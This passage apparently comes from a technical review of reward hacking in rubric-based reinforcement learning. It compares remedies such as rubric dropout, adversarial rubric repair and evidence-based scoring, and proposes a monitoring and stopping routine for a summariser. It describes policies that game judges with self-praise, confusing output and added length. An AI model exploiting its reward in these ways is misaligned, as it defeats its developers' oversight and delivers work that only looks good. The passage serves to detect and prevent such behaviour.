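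In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the scoring program recorded a 3 out of 5 each time without reporting an error. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the placeholder rubric. A person caught the mistake during an audit. A summariser's reward program could have the same weakness. If it gives unreadable verdicts a middling score, the policy can raise its reward by writing summaries that confuse the judge. The program should instead ask the judge again or leave that summary out of the update.

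Case reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Developers report the failures they notice. They rarely repeat the training without the fix, so it's hard to tell how much the fix helped. Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from the report's list of failures. The report's test sets for compliance reviews also had fewer than 20 cases each, so the jump in the pass rate is based on few examples. Controlled experiments such as CHERRL, which adds a known bias to the judge, are better evidence of cause.

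Self-praise should be easy to ban from summaries, because a summary has no reason to comment on its own quality, but a ban only stops tricks that people have already noticed. When one flaw was closed, the policies trained by Lyu and colleagues soon began exploiting another.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout tries to make every shortcut less reliable, including ones nobody has noticed. At each training step, a program hides a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

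$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in K} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j \in K} w_j}$$

Here $K$ is the set of criteria the program keeps at that step, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The program scores all responses in a GRPO group on the same subset, because otherwise one could score higher just by drawing easier criteria. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

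Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established explanation, that randomly hiding criteria gives a noisier training signal to a response that depends on one criterion than to one that is better in several ways. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If the program hides each criterion with a probability of one half, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3.

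Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored answers to separate benchmark questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges' scores grew from 29 to as much as 44 points.

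The table gives results for that model size. The peak is the best reference score at any point, and the other figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Task | Criteria hidden | Peak reference score | Later reference score | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 points |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
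| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline, but most of the gap remained. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have produced a better policy than continuing with dropout, especially in science, where the ordinary peak was 10 points above the later average with dropout. Hiding about 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the later score to 27.7%, below the score without dropout.

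Most settings were run only once, and the main exception shows that a gain in one run may not repeat. With half of the medical criteria hidden, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

Yang and colleagues also tested hiding similar criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement and the program hides each independently with probability one half, all three disappear one time in eight. Hiding them as a block removes the requirement half the time. The change raised reference scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where comparing the earlier runs would have given a loss of 1.1 points.

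They also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which the judge's verdicts varied most within a group, and the later medical score fell to 27.0%. The stage-wise weighting that He and colleagues tested on Reddit summaries also favours criteria with varied scores, so this result is a reason for caution about it.

For summaries, dropout would suit a long list of key facts better than a rubric with three broad criteria. Hiding the faithfulness criterion would leave false statements unpenalised, even if only for one step, so the program should always keep it and hide only key facts. Dropout also can't add a missing criterion to the rubric.

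### Separating excellent outputs from good ones

A rubric can stop being useful because every good output satisfies it. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in scoring the best outputs do the most damage. In theory, training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model multiplies the probability of an output with reward $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before training and $\beta$ is 0.1, 63% of outputs after training come from the original top tenth by reward. Fewer than 1% come from the original bottom half, so confusing two poor outputs does little harm.

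In this model, the reward depends only on an output's true quality, so two equally good outputs always score the same. It leaves out scoring errors triggered by a particular feature of the output, such as self-praise.

To find criteria that separate the best outputs, the program uses the current rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 identifies how the two differ and adds or revises criteria to capture the difference, and the process repeats. In one medical example, two answers tied until the rubric gained a criterion about stating that urgent imaging was necessary.

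Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last column is the share of pairs of good answers in which the answer GPT-4.1 preferred also had the higher rubric score, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | General | Health | Finance | Agreement on good answers |
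|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a strong model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four such pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

In longer health and finance runs, scores from the unrefined rubrics peaked early and fell quickly, while those from the most refined rubrics held up for much longer. On two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning was worthwhile only with refined rubrics. Training the model to imitate the strong model's answers gave win rates of 35.9% on general prompts and 25.8% on health, better than reinforcement learning with the unrefined rubric.

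GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates mainly show that refinement captured more of GPT-4.1's preferences. The score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which gives some outside support for refinement.

A developer could apply the method to pairs of strong summaries of the same article, but each comparison could add another detail that a summary must include. The medical experiments on incomplete rubrics suggest that a long list of such criteria encourages long outputs. Limiting the number of key facts would help.

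### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric by trying to exploit them first:

1. An attacking model writes a response that should meet every criterion but fail the task in some important way.
2. The judge marks the response. If it gets full credit, another model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the failure is real and serious.
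3. A repair model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the flawed response now loses credit and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a revision. In a simple example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that gives Paris but places it in Asia gets full credit until the repair adds a check for that error.

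Averaged over nine sets of paired answers, accuracy at picking the better answer was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the unrepaired ones and 74.0% with the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate flaws. The repairs mostly made existing criteria more precise. On JudgeBench, for example, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

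Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 chatbot prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 evaluated the results, and models trained with the repaired rubrics scored highest on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate of the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 15.6% before training to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% with repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, which started stronger, the corresponding rates were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%, so repair added 0.7 percentage points.

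Because the evaluator and the training judge came from the same developer, they may have shared some errors. The trial also compared final scores instead of tracking exploitation during training, so its evidence that repair reduces reward hacking is indirect.

The main drawback is that every prompt needs several rounds of model calls. For a summariser with one fixed rubric, the attacks would need to cover only a sample of documents. An attacker might write a summary that reports a drug's benefits accurately but leaves out that the trial ended early because of side effects. If that summary passes every criterion, the developer has found a missing requirement before the policy exploits it.

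### Requiring evidence for credit

A better rubric does not help when the judge gives vacuous credit, which Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to prevent. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1. Satisfaction measures whether the response meets the criterion, coverage whether the required content is present, and support whether the evidence backs it up. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score:

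$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{sat}}, u_k^{\text{cov}}, u_k^{\text{sup}})$$

The method allows a judge to give no credit when it scores satisfaction at 0.9 but coverage at 0 because the required content is absent. The method still fails if all three scores contain the same error.

A second reward, with a weight of 0.3, comes from a small reader model instead of the judge. The reader answers multiple-choice questions about important facts using only the response. The question builders try to exclude questions that the reader can answer without the response. This idea would transfer well to summaries, because a failure to answer who won a court case would identify a specific omission in the summary.

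MetaRubric also changes the rubric as training proceeds. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, but limits the increase so that an optional criterion can't outweigh an essential one. It rewrites unclear criteria too, and accepts a revision only if the judge then agrees more closely with reference verdicts on held-out cases and the requirement stays the same. All these roles used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the reference verdicts could share the training judge's errors.

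Experts supplied the correct answers for PubMedQA, where models answer yes, no or maybe from a medical abstract. The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
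| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6 to 20 points but Dr. GRPO by less than 2, which is within the uncertainty of a 500-question test. On HealthBench-Hard, with GPT-5.5 as the evaluator, Dr. GRPO scored slightly higher than MetaRubric for Qwen3-4B (13.3 to 13.0). Dr. GRPO, a simpler change to the training algorithm, therefore provides much of the apparent gain over GRPO. Each configuration had only one run.

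Removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, and freezing the criteria and their weights lowered it by 3.2. However, changing the rubric helped only when the changes were made during training. When Fan and Yoon trained a new copy of Qwen3-4B on the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8.

### Training the rubric writer alongside the policy

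*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubric at every step. Two small sets of added parameters turn one base model into both a policy and a rubric writer. For each medical question, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics.

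The rubric writer has its own reward, which gives equal weight to four goals. Its rubrics should spread the answers' scores apart, cover different qualities, resemble a human-written rubric for the question, and help the policy improve its answers in revision. Rewarding spread has the same weakness as stage-wise weighting, because a vague criterion that makes the judge inconsistent could earn the rubric writer more reward than a clear one.

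On HealthBench-Hard, the 4-billion-parameter model earned 36.6% of the available points after joint training, compared with 27.8% after training on fixed human-written rubrics and 22.5% with no training. The same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied the reward and the final scores, so some of this gain may be specific to that judge. Each experiment was also run only once. Rubrics from an untrained rubric writer also led to higher scores than the fixed human-written ones, so joint training explains only part of the difference.

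The human-written rubrics were still important. A model trained without them scored 34.0% on HealthBench-Hard, but on a second medical benchmark, RaR-Medicine, it scored 41.7%, compared with 56.0% for the untrained model. The full method took 60.5 hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model, 78% longer than training on fixed rubrics.

### Choosing a remedy for a summariser

None of these five trials tested summaries, and none of the results above comes from people rating the trained models' outputs.

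| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Who or what measured success | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide random criteria | Judge errors on particular criteria | Separate reference judge | No judge calls |
| Compare the best outputs | Missing criteria | Rubric-writing model, benchmarks | Strong answers and comparisons for each prompt |
| Attack and repair | Missing or vague criteria | Larger model from the judge's developer | Up to seven rounds for each prompt |
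| Require evidence | Judge errors and vague criteria | Expert answers, separate judge | Three scores per criterion, rubric updates |
| Train the rubric writer | Criteria that no longer separate outputs | The training judge | 78% more training time |

A summariser with a fixed rubric can probably do without a rubric writer. Changing the rubric during training makes rewards from different steps hard to compare, which makes it harder to decide when to stop. Trying to exploit the rubric on a few dozen documents takes less work than adding a rubric writer and is a better first step. Having a separate reader model answer questions is a promising way to check completeness.

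### A monitoring routine

The dropout trials suggest that choosing the right checkpoint can matter more than the remedy. Before training starts, a developer can prepare for that choice by setting aside 200 documents for monitoring and another 200 for a final test, and saving the starting model's summaries of all 400. Neither set should influence the rubric or the weights.

Every 20 steps, the current policy should summarise the 200 monitoring documents, and both the training judge and a judge from another model family should score the summaries on each criterion. Wahi's warning sign also works here: the training score rises while the held-out score does not. Over 600 steps, the second judge would score 6,000 summaries, about 2% of the number the training judge scores if training uses 64 documents and eight summaries per document at each step. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per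 token as GPT-4o mini in the dropout trials, and at that ratio the second judge would add roughly 40% to the judging bill. Checking every 40 steps would halve that added cost.

**A program should measure length and copying.** One measure of copying is the share of a summary's words that fall in runs of ten or more words taken directly from the source. A limit of 1.5 times the starting length would have caught the medical policy whose answers nearly tripled in length, but not the 24% increase in the length of the Reddit summaries after RLAIF, so people should also compare summaries of similar length.

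Wahi includes test cases that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a warning. The equivalent for summaries is to include a few plausible key facts that the source doesn't contain. If the training judge credits a summary with one of them, either the judge has made an error or the summariser has invented the fact. These items belong only in the monitoring set, because rewarding them would encourage the summariser to make things up.

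Every 100 steps, people should compare about 50 new summaries with the starting model's, without knowing which is which, and check the new ones against the source. Fifty comparisons have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so they can detect only a large change in preference. Reading the 20 summaries whose training reward has risen most is a better way to spot new forms of reward hacking. The sample should include some summaries that both judges rate highly.

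The developer should write down the stopping rule before the first training step. For example, the rule could be to stop when the second judge's average falls at least 0.03 below its best value, on a scale from 0 to 1, at two checks in a row. If the change in a single document's score between checks has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change over 200 documents has a standard error of 0.014, so a drop of 0.03 is probably real. Training should also stop if length or copying passes its limit, or if the readers find a repeated false statement or a phrase aimed at the judge. The self-internalization gap could be another signal once someone has tested it on summaries.

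After stopping, the developer returns to the checkpoint with the best score from the second judge, provided it meets the other limits. Picking the best of 30 checkpoints inflates that score slightly, so in the final test people compare the checkpoint's summaries of the other 200 documents with the starting model's. If they don't prefer the new summaries, the developer should keep the starting model, however much the reward has risen.
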